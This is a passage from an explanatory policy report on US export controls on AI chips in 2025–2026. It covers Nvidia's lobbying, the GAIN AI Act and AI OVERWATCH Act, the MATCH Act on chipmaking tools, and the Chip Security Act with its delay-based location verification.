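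### Access to officials

Most of what the public knows about Nvidia's influence comes from reporters' sources, but Huang has put some of it on the record. He testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, after returning as chief executive. He said that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). His testimony establishes that he had unusually close access to the administration, but not that this access changed a rule.

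Tim Teter, the general counsel who helped direct the campaign of nearly $10.5 million, spoke to government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day, according to unnamed sources cited by CBS News.

Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, was responsible for both lobbying and compliance, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told House lawmakers that Teter also handled checks on customers, according to a summary by the Republican majority of the Foreign Affairs Committee. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*, relays a CNN report that Teter helped shape the export rules and a *New York Times* report that he contacted the Commerce Department agents investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. An executive whose job includes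 winning looser rules has a conflict of interest when he also decides how strictly to apply the existing ones, though officials need technical advice from chipmakers and some of this contact would be ordinary in any regulated industry.

New limits also met resistance inside the Commerce Department. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 11 November that Lutnick had stalled new curbs on Nvidia's sales to China even though Trump had approved action three times. Their sources are unnamed too. But when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued new restrictions days later, its statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This gives the story some support, because agencies rarely announce that other departments wrote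 their rules. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

### Tighter rules in 2026

From November 2023, sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Diffusion Rule absorbed that requirement for the most powerful chips, so when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, some exporters questioned whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did.

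By then the confusion had lasted a year. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which one unnamed person in the supply chain estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through the loophole. A single unnamed source is weak evidence for such a large number. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because the Commerce Department had already imposed the requirement on it by letter. BIS let data centres keep using the chips they already had.

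Combined with the January rule, the guidance also meant that a Chinese company could get case-by-case review for H200s in Hangzhou, while its subsidiary in Malaysia faced a presumption of denial for the same chips.

Chinese companies could still rent chips in someone else's data centre. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

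The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there. Bloomberg had reported a draft covering Malaysia and Thailand as early as July 2025. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

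Dille (2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*) calls this rule the first policy response to the scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. The scandal probably hastened the rule more than it shaped its contents, given the 2025 draft and Trump's reported earlier approvals.

The November rule also repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS had stopped enforcing it. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster advises them to look closely at the 12 million threshold and at how BIS adds up computing power across linked data centres.

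## Why did cloud companies and AI labs back a bill that Nvidia opposed?

In the autumn of 2025, Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported a bill that would have limited Nvidia's sales to China. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to countries under US arms embargoes. Cloud companies stood to get priority access to scarce chips and, in later drafts, permission to send chips to their own data centres abroad without a licence. AI labs stood to gain because their Chinese competitors would have less hardware.

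### How the bill would have worked

The sponsors, Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, revised the bill over time. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the version they introduced as a separate bill on 6 November, covered data-centre chips sold to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country. Its limits were low enough to cover Nvidia's H20.

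Before applying for an export licence, the seller had to announce that the chips were available and give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for them. A buyer who asked then had another 15 business days to take material steps towards the purchase, so the two periods could last six weeks. The seller also had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for that chip, or for a comparable one that used similar production lines or supplies. It had to certify that it could not reasonably foresee the export causing a backlog within 12 months, and that it was not giving foreign buyers better terms. If the seller did not provide this certification, the Commerce Department had to refuse the licence.

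The backlog test was much harsher than the other requirement. Suppose Nvidia wanted to sell 100,000 H20s to a Chinese company and an American start-up asked for 500. Under the other requirement, Nvidia would have to let the start-up buy its 500 but could still apply to export the remaining 99,500. Under the backlog test, Nvidia might not be able to export any if Microsoft was waiting for an overdue shipment of Blackwell chips from similar production lines.

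An order counted as backlog only if the seller could not fill it within "commercially standard" lead times. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that supported the bill, noted that in late 2024 Nvidia had sold its Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead. Nvidia had no backlog if the standard wait was a year, but an enormous one if it was three months. The bill gave Commerce 90 days to write guidance on such questions.

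### Data centres abroad without a licence

Cloud companies had less reason to support the amendment that Banks and Warren filed on 2 September (Congressional Record, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025). It would have required a licence to send advanced chips to most countries, with no exemption for American operators.

The companion bill from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), dated 30 October, and the November Senate bill both included an exemption for "trusted" American companies. A trusted company could send chips to any country outside the embargoed group without the licence that existing rules might require, provided it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, it had to meet security standards, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and pass annual checks. Owners from embargoed countries could hold no more than 10 per cent of the company.

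This was close to the Diffusion Rule's terms for American cloud companies, but without the limit on how much computing power they could put in any one middle-group country. Microsoft could probably have met the main condition, since it had told the Senate Commerce Committee that more than half of its $80 billion in yearly infrastructure spending went to the United States. That spending includes land and cooling, though, so it is only a rough guide to where the chips are.

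| Provision | Nvidia | Microsoft | Amazon | Small US buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First refusal | Sales to China take longer and may fall through | Can claim chips meant for China | Same, but needs Nvidia less because it designs its own chips | Goes ahead of Chinese buyers, but not of Microsoft |
| Backlog test | One overdue American order could block an export | Its overdue orders could block sales to Chinese rivals | Same | Its overdue order counts as much as Microsoft's |
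| No better terms for foreigners | Can't offer China special discounts | Little change | Little change | Some protection against worse terms than Chinese buyers get |
| Trusted-operator exemption | Easier sales to American clouds abroad, no help with foreign buyers | Can expand abroad with fewer licences | Same | Almost no effect |

Supporters often talked about start-ups and universities, but the bill barred officials from ranking one American buyer above another, so Nvidia could have kept serving Microsoft first. The backlog test might have given small buyers some leverage, since Nvidia would have had a reason to clear their orders before applying to export. But many small companies rent computing power instead of buying chips, so they would have benefited only if cloud companies passed on their gains.

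First refusal may not have been worth much to the cloud companies either. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) cites their executives' remarks to investors that October. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company had been short of space and power, not chips, for the past few years. Amazon's Andy Jassy also named power as the likely bottleneck, though he thought it might later be chips. The exemption therefore looks like the bigger attraction, which fits Caputo and Curi's report that Amazon and Microsoft liked the changes to the bill.

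### Who took which side

Microsoft supported the bill publicly, but Amazon did not. Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials from Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff they favoured the bill. Amazon declined to comment. The same report listed Anthropic as a supporter and said that Google and Meta had taken no position.

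In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra (2025), urged a Senate subcommittee on 2 December to keep strict controls on AI chips and resist exports of the H200. The testimony did not mention the GAIN AI Act.

OpenAI took no known public position on the bill, and its earlier statements on export controls were mixed. In March 2025 it suggested a global ban on Huawei chips, according to Fortune (2025), while Google complained that the Diffusion Rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. According to Windows Central, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that he doubted export controls would work, since China might build its own factories or find other workarounds.

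AMD took no known public position either, though the bill would have restricted its sales too. Legis1 lists three outside lobbying firms working for AMD, one of which charged $80,000 a quarter. AMD could also rely on Nvidia and the trade associations to argue against the bill.

Nvidia openly attacked the bill, as did the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose president, John Neuffer (2025), wrote to congressional leaders on 5 September. Three days later, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2025) sent its own letter on behalf of 80 member companies. ITI described the letter as their collective opinion and not the position of any one company, so it is hard to infer much about an individual member that stayed silent. OpenAI and Google were both members in 2026.

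### From the Senate to the final text

In September, David Sacks was already asking Senate Republicans to drop the bill, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration feared the bill would interfere with plans to sell American chips widely and with recent deals on sales to China.

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act anyway on 9 October, in what Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) describes as a package of noncontroversial amendments. This was quick, but it meant senators never had to vote on the act by itself. The House defence bill had no equivalent, so the measure's survival depended on House and Senate negotiators.

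Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China* reported that White House officials, including Sacks, told Banks the bill would have limited effect because Commerce already regulated chip exports. They also argued that the bill would damage the president's strategy, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it would have limited effect. In November the White House Office of Legislative Affairs joined the effort against the bill, and officials called lawmakers including Steve Scalise, the House majority leader. Caputo and Curi, citing four unnamed sources, judged that the bill's chances were by then "slim to none".

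Huang came to Washington on 3 December, discussed export controls with Trump and then met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee behind closed doors, according to Brown (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*. John Kennedy, a Republican on the committee, skipped the meeting because he did not consider Huang an objective source. Warren complained that Huang was lobbying Republicans in secret. Huang also told reporters outside House Speaker Mike Johnson's office that the bill was "even more detrimental" than the Diffusion Rule, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*.

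The timing makes it doubtful that Huang's meeting with Trump led to the bill's removal, although TechRadar linked the two. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) appeared shortly before 1 p.m. in Washington on the day of the meetings, and the bill had already been in serious trouble for two weeks. Any influence Huang had on the outcome probably came earlier, through Sacks and the president.

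*Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, in Transport Topics, called the bill's removal a loss for Microsoft and Amazon as well as for China hawks. The bill had both commercial backers and security advocates, which, under Yandle's theory, should have given it good odds. But negotiators could leave it out quietly, and the White House wanted them to.

Some of the GAIN AI Act survived in the January 2026 H200 rule, which adopted the bill's core principles, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The rule's certification about American orders supports this claim, but cloud companies did not get their exemption. Warren and Banks later worked on a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Warren called a "re-work" of the GAIN AI Act, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026).

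### Was there a shortage to fix?

*The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. It cites Nvidia's assurance that the company never deprives American customers to serve the rest of the world, and a July 2025 remark by White House science adviser Michael Kratsios that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years.

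Americans for Responsible Innovation replied by quoting Huang, who had told investors in August that "everything's sold out." The group added that if Nvidia did have chips to spare, it could fill its American orders and export the rest, so the bill would hardly hurt the company.

This is a strong reply to Nvidia, which was telling Congress and its shareholders rather different things, but it is a weaker argument for the bill. If there was no shortage, American buyers did not need the bill's help, and Nvidia would still have faced the notices, delays and legal risk.

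Brookings argued that a right of first refusal does damage even when nobody uses it, because a Chinese buyer that knows it can lose a deal at the last moment will offer less or go to Huawei. Brookings also worried that public notices would reveal too much to competitors. The November bill partly addressed this second concern by not requiring sellers to publish prices, contract terms or customers' names. It did not address the first, though anyone who wants China to have fewer American chips may not regard a lost sale as damage.

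Nvidia's complaint that the bill was vague is harder to dismiss, because sellers would have had to predict 12 months of demand and officials could have judged those predictions with hindsight. The November bill limited the test to material information that the seller knew, including what it had told investors, so Huang's remark on the earnings call could have counted against Nvidia's licence applications.

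Neuffer's September letter raised problems that the sponsors later fixed, at least on paper. He warned that any American could block exports indefinitely by signalling interest, and that the bill would restrict chips for games consoles and extend controls to more than 140 new countries. The November text required buyers to follow through, excluded chips not for data centres and applied the certification only to sales to embargoed countries. Americans for Responsible Innovation had told senators on 9 September that the bill put no restrictions on exports to partners and allies, but this understated the restrictions in the earlier text.

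CSIS also called the bill protectionism rather than a security measure. This criticism has some merit, because the bill set no ceiling on exports. If supply had caught up with American demand, Nvidia could have applied to sell China as many chips as it liked. But supply was tight in 2025, and putting American customers first was politically useful. Bloomberg's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) describes the bill's "America first" framing as designed to appeal to the administration.

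Amazon and Microsoft, which supported the bill, both donate to Brookings. Brookings published its criticism of the bill on the day news broke of the bill's removal.

### What AI labs gain, and what Anthropic says

A Chinese lab with fewer chips can train fewer large models and serve fewer customers. That helps American labs that sell access to closed models, because some of their cheapest competition comes from China. Nvidia, by contrast, can earn money from AI no matter who makes the model. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic warned about the risks of Chinese open models in summer 2026, while Huang called such models "excellent".

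Anthropic gives security reasons for its position. Chhabra told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI. He argued that China was strong in energy and talent and meaningfully behind only in computing power, and that its military could draw on commercial AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling the H200 to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

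Sacks has accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was talking about state AI laws, but the same suspicion applies to lobbying on chip exports. It is difficult to test, because a company that sincerely fears Chinese AI and one that merely wants weaker competitors would both lobby for export controls. The useful evidence comes from cases where the two motives would lead a company to take different positions.

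There is some evidence that Anthropic's motives were not purely commercial. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, which Amodei says cost it significant short-term revenue. The move also had a commercial benefit if, as Chhabra alleges, Chinese labs train their models to mimic American ones, because cutting off customers makes that harder. A year later Anthropic left ITI because the group was trying to strip three chip bills from the defence bill, Caputo and Curi reported. OpenAI, which faces the same Chinese competitors, was still a member, so a commercial interest in weaker Chinese labs cannot by itself explain the difference.

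Anthropic's argument could be right even if its motives were entirely commercial, because whether more chips would help China's military depends on facts about chips and the military. Nvidia's case for selling to China should also be judged on the facts, even though Nvidia has a stake in it. A company's interest matters more when others have to take its word, as with Nvidia's claim that no American customer loses out or Anthropic's account of its lost revenue. It also affects which arguments Congress hears most often, because companies pay to promote the ones that help them.

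People outside the AI companies made much the same case. The signatories of a letter supporting the bill included Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and David Feith and Chris McGuire, both formerly of the National Security Council, according to MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*.

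## Why did Congress return to chip limits in 2026?

In early December 2025 supporters of chip limits in Congress lost their bill, the GAIN AI Act, when negotiators left it out of the defence bill. On 8 December Trump announced that China could buy the H200, a far more powerful chip than it could buy before. Six weeks later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a tougher bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, by 42 votes to 2.

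The GAIN AI Act would have given American customers priority, whereas the new bill would let Congress block sales to China. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put a version of the new bill into the fiscal 2027 defence bill, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines and the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips.

### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would work

Khawam explains that the committee's version sorts chips into two classes, mainly by processing performance. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall into the lower class. Before the Commerce Department could approve a sale of these chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, it would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days ahead, or 60 days during the summer recess. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale.

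The president could veto the resolution, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. If every member voted, that would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, so a president who wanted the sale would need only 34 senators on his side.

For the higher class, which includes Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, Commerce would have to refuse every licence, and the president could not waive the ban. The same ban would cover any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reached the lower class's limits on processing performance or performance density. Nvidia could therefore still sell China an H200 if Congress did not block the sale, but not a new chip of similar power. A new chip below the lower class's limits would fall outside the ban, as the H20 fell outside earlier ones.

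An exemption for "trusted" operators would make it easier for American cloud companies to export chips to their own data centres outside the restricted countries. They lost a similar exemption when negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act.

The bill would also cancel existing licences for sales of these chips to the restricted countries, including any that Commerce had granted under the January H200 rule. Commerce could not issue new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. An administration that wanted to sell chips would have a good reason to write its strategy quickly. But the bill's performance limits would then stay fixed for at least another 24 months.

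### What Congress can learn from arms sales

The 30-day notice comes from the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which gives Congress a similar chance to stop major weapons sales. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions under that law, and none has blocked a sale.

Congress has still had some influence over arms sales, mostly before the formal notice. The State Department lets the committees review a proposed sale privately, usually for 20 to 40 days, and a committee's chair or senior minority member can put a hold on it. The department generally waits until the objection is settled. But a hold has no legal force, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ignored one and went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel.

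The AI OVERWATCH Act copies the formal notice without the private consultation. Khawam thinks writing the consultation into law would probably be counterproductive, because consultation works only when both branches want it to. That seems unlikely for chips, since Congress would be trying to restrain an administration that opposes Congress's policy. The Act's 30-day window would probably delay and publicise H200 sales more often than it stopped them. Delay and publicity still have some value, because a buyer may not wait and officials may not want to publicly defend selling to a particular Chinese customer.

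The outright ban on stronger chips is therefore the more powerful part of the bill. Khawam would prefer to extend congressional review to those chips too, because a ban written into law can stay in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. Those who want to ban the sales reply that review is too weak when the president can veto the result, and the 300 failed resolutions are evidence for their view.

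The White House had a different objection, that the bill intruded on presidential authority. David Sacks reposted a social media post calling it an assault on that authority and added the word "Correct." The complaint is politically accurate but constitutionally weak, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce and Congress has used a defence bill this way before. The fiscal 1999 bill moved commercial satellites under the stricter rules for arms exports, after a dispute over technology transfers to China.

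### The influencer campaign

A few days before the committee vote, conservative influencers including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale attacked the bill in near-identical posts. Several claimed that it would let Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, "greenlight" chip sales to China, although the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, had written it and most of its cosponsors were Republicans. Two of the posts had the same typo, a lower-case L in place of the capital I in "AI", an error that people are more likely to copy than to make independently.

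Model Republic, which documented the posts, found that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid political campaigns before. Mast blamed Huang and his "paid minions". Huang opposed the bill, and Nvidia stood to lose billions from it. But Nvidia has not confirmed any connection, and the funder, if there was one, remains unknown. The posts evidently did not sway the committee, where only two members voted no and one voted present.

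### The MATCH Act and the machines that make chips

In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) names Republicans John Moolenaar and Pete Ricketts and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer among the bill's sponsors.

China has never received ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. Its chipmakers instead bought more than $13 billion worth of older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines between 2024 and early 2026. They can expose each wafer several times to print finer patterns than a single DUV exposure allows. This costs more and spoils more chips, but it is how Huawei gets its Ascend AI processors.

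The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that make such equipment 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing it in China. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. According to the sponsors, as relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, Commerce would have to do this, but IO+ describes it as a power that Commerce could use. If the power is optional, a president who wanted good relations with the Dutch, or a trade deal with China, could leave it unused.

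The MATCH Act also strengthens the case for limiting chip sales. Supporters of limits usually answer Nvidia's warning about Huawei by saying that Huawei cannot make enough chips, but that holds only while Chinese factories lack good chipmaking machines.

ASML opposes the bill. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese competitors to build their own tools faster. Moolenaar expects China to build its own tools anyway, learn from ASML's machines and eventually drive the company out of the market. ASML's repair business in China brings in $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but IO+ puts the total Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach into other countries' export policy "unacceptable between partners".

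Applied Materials and Lam Research, two of the largest American toolmakers, have taken no known public position on the bill, and their interests are mixed. They already have to refuse some orders under American controls, so they would benefit if foreign competitors could no longer fill those orders. But both sell a great deal to China and could suffer if Beijing retaliated. Tokyo Electron, the leading Japanese toolmaker, has no known public position either. It has less to gain than the Americans, since the bill would restrict its sales much as it would restrict ASML's.

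### Into the defence bill

By July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three bills, but none had become law. Their Senate supporters, led by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, sought to add them to the defence bill. *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item that the office reposted on 15 July, reported that all three would be in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that senior senators assemble before a floor debate. The version in the amendment shortened the ban on the strongest chips from two years to 18 months.

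Senator Jim Banks presented the bill as support for the president, and his office said it would write Trump's existing restrictions into law. Trump had not allowed Blackwell sales to China, so the ban would hold him to his own policy. This made the bill harder for the White House to attack than one that openly reversed the president's decisions. For weaker chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that exports would not reduce American supply or let unauthorised users reach the chips remotely. Banks's list of key provisions omitted the exemption for trusted cloud companies and the cancellation of existing licences.

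Banks also announced, prematurely, that he had "secured" the bill's place in the Senate defence bill. That same day, 14 July, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the Iran war. The comparison that Cooper and Burke published in mid-October suggests that the full Senate had still not passed a defence bill by then. The House passed its own version in July by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The chip measures again depended on a few negotiators, as the GAIN AI Act had a year earlier.

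Nvidia and AMD tried the approach that had worked in 2025. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, relays a Politico report from 29 September that both companies had stepped up contacts with the White House and senior Commerce officials because they wanted the administration to persuade lawmakers to remove or soften the provisions. Huang was due at the White House that day to meet Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson. A week earlier, he and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had attended a state dinner for Xi Jinping.

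This time the White House appears to have negotiated over the text. Its officials gave congressional staff feedback on the export measures in late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*. The year before, officials had simply asked Congress to reject the GAIN AI Act. The changes they requested in 2026 are not public, so it is unclear how far the chipmakers' requests shaped them.

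The administration did not want tighter limits on every chip. In late November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). His position is compatible with a bill that bans only the newest chips outright.

### The election and Huang's resignation

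In November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation* reported that they were already investigating Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers and the administration's licensing of those sales. Warren is due to chair the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export-control bills. Chipmakers therefore had less to gain from another year's delay, because the next bill might be stricter. But a Democratic Congress would still need Republican votes to override a veto.

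Congress returned to chip limits in 2026 after President Trump said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. Some lawmakers objected that the chips could strengthen China's military. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress power to review and block exports of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries.

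The reinstatement angered members of both parties. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, responded by urging Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, and Warren called the board's decision "reckless" (Reuters, *US legislators criticise Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, 2026). A few conservatives still argued against adding chip limits to the defence bill, including the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026).

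Stanciuc reports that the scandal increased support in Washington for the MATCH Act. It may have helped the other bills too, but it cannot explain how they got into the defence bill, because the 42 to 2 vote came ten months before Huang resigned and senior senators had backed all three measures by July. The scandal probably mattered most in the final weeks, when it made it harder to defend quietly removing them.

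### Nvidia's change of position

On 30 November, shortly before Huang was due to testify, Nvidia announced a compliance programme. It would require "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI computing power, to use a tool that checks who is using its advanced chips and where. Nvidia also promised to apply a Commerce licensing rule to data centres anywhere in the world that serve restricted countries, and to create compliance and security jobs. It said it would support efforts by Congress to decide which chips, and how many, can go to countries of concern.

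Huang had spent years arguing for looser limits. Nvidia now supported congressional limits in general, which left it free to dispute the details. By then, its support also put little revenue at risk. Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the latest quarter, but that was only about 2 per cent of its total revenue.

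Huang also faced closed-door questioning, most of which remains private, so the public record comes mainly from the Senate Banking Committee's open hearing on 3 December. He acknowledged there that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. ABC News' *Nvidia faces challenges despite Huang's return* (2026) reported that Ricketts told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say", and wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors.

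Banks asked how Nvidia could now support limits after spending $5 million the year before to defeat his bill, the GAIN AI Act. He was right that Nvidia had reversed its position, but he overstated what it spent against the bill. The $5 million is close to Nvidia's total disclosed federal lobbying spending for 2025, which covered other subjects too.

### The text in early December

Shortly before the hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to let the three bills into the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this his first signal of support for them. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and, citing Bloomberg, that the final text could appear within days. The negotiators had not released the text by 4 December, and both chambers still had to pass the bill.

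The terms below for December are those Faisal reports.

| Subject | Early version, 2026 | Reported terms, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips for China | Mandatory denial, with limits fixed for at least 24 months after a government strategy | Ban of at least 18 months |
| H200-class chips for China | 30 days for Congress to block a licence | 30 days for Congress to block a licence |
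| Foreign chipmaking equipment | Allies have 150 days to match US rules | Allies have 150 days to match US rules |
| Servicing restricted machines in China | Banned | Allowed with US permission |

The December terms also include language, backed by the Republican senator Dave McCormick, on Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres.

The change on servicing benefits ASML, which could keep some of its maintenance business if Washington agreed. It also gives American officials continuing leverage over the company. Public reports do not show whether ASML, the Dutch government or someone else secured the change.

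If Trump signed the bill in late December 2026, a two-year chip ban would run until a few weeks before he leaves office in January 2029. The shorter, 18-month ban could expire in June 2028, leaving his administration about seven months to approve Blackwell sales without another vote in Congress.

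## Who opposes tracking exported chips, and on what grounds?

The main opponents of tracking exported chips are trade associations for the chip and technology industries, led by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). They argue that tracking would create security holes, cost too much, put off foreign buyers and miss many smugglers. They oppose the Chip Security Act, one of three bills that congressional leaders agreed to put in the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The Act would not bar any new country or company from buying American chips, which makes it harder to oppose than a sales ban.

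### What the bill requires

Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. Its House sponsors included the Republican Bill Huizenga and the Democrat Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed computer chips. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, to show whether someone had diverted them to China or another forbidden destination. Companies would have to tell BIS if the mechanism could not rule out diversion or if there were signs of tampering.

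Despite its name, the mechanism doesn't have to be part of the chip. A draft posted by the House Rules Committee (2025) would allow periodic audits at the buyer's site, location checks by signal, other methods that Commerce approves, or a certificate from an American company that it still has all its chips and controls them securely. The last option would suit American cloud companies with data centres abroad, since they could comply mostly through paperwork.

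The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the record copied in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, by Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, quotes the revised text at length and compares it with the original.

| Requirement | May 2025 bill | March 2026 version |
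|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Use of stronger mechanisms | Commerce "shall" require suitable ones | Commerce "may" require them, up to two years after the study |

If the bill became law in December 2026, exporters might not need a basic mechanism until December 2027, or a stronger one until about December 2030, if ever. Rehman assumes that the SIA got the deadlines extended. This has some support, because Huizenga said in a House Foreign Affairs Committee press release that the bill had benefited from "industry feedback". But he also credited technical help from the administration, and did not say who had asked for which change.

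The terms Faisal reported in December 2026 call for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The reported terms don't go that far, because a company could comply by having someone count its chips.

### Timing a signal

The best-known technical method is delay-based location verification. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, described it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a signal. The chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the round trip.

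No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server contacts it, the signal took at most five milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. If the signal travels through optical fibre, the limit is 1,000 kilometres. The chip is usually closer than the limit because cables take detours and the chip needs time to answer. The vacuum figure is safer for enforcement, since a smuggler might use a radio link that is faster than fibre.

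If the server is in Singapore, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out a data centre in mainland China, because even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. Ruling out China is harder in Hanoi, which is about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server next to a data centre there would need a reply within about one millisecond.

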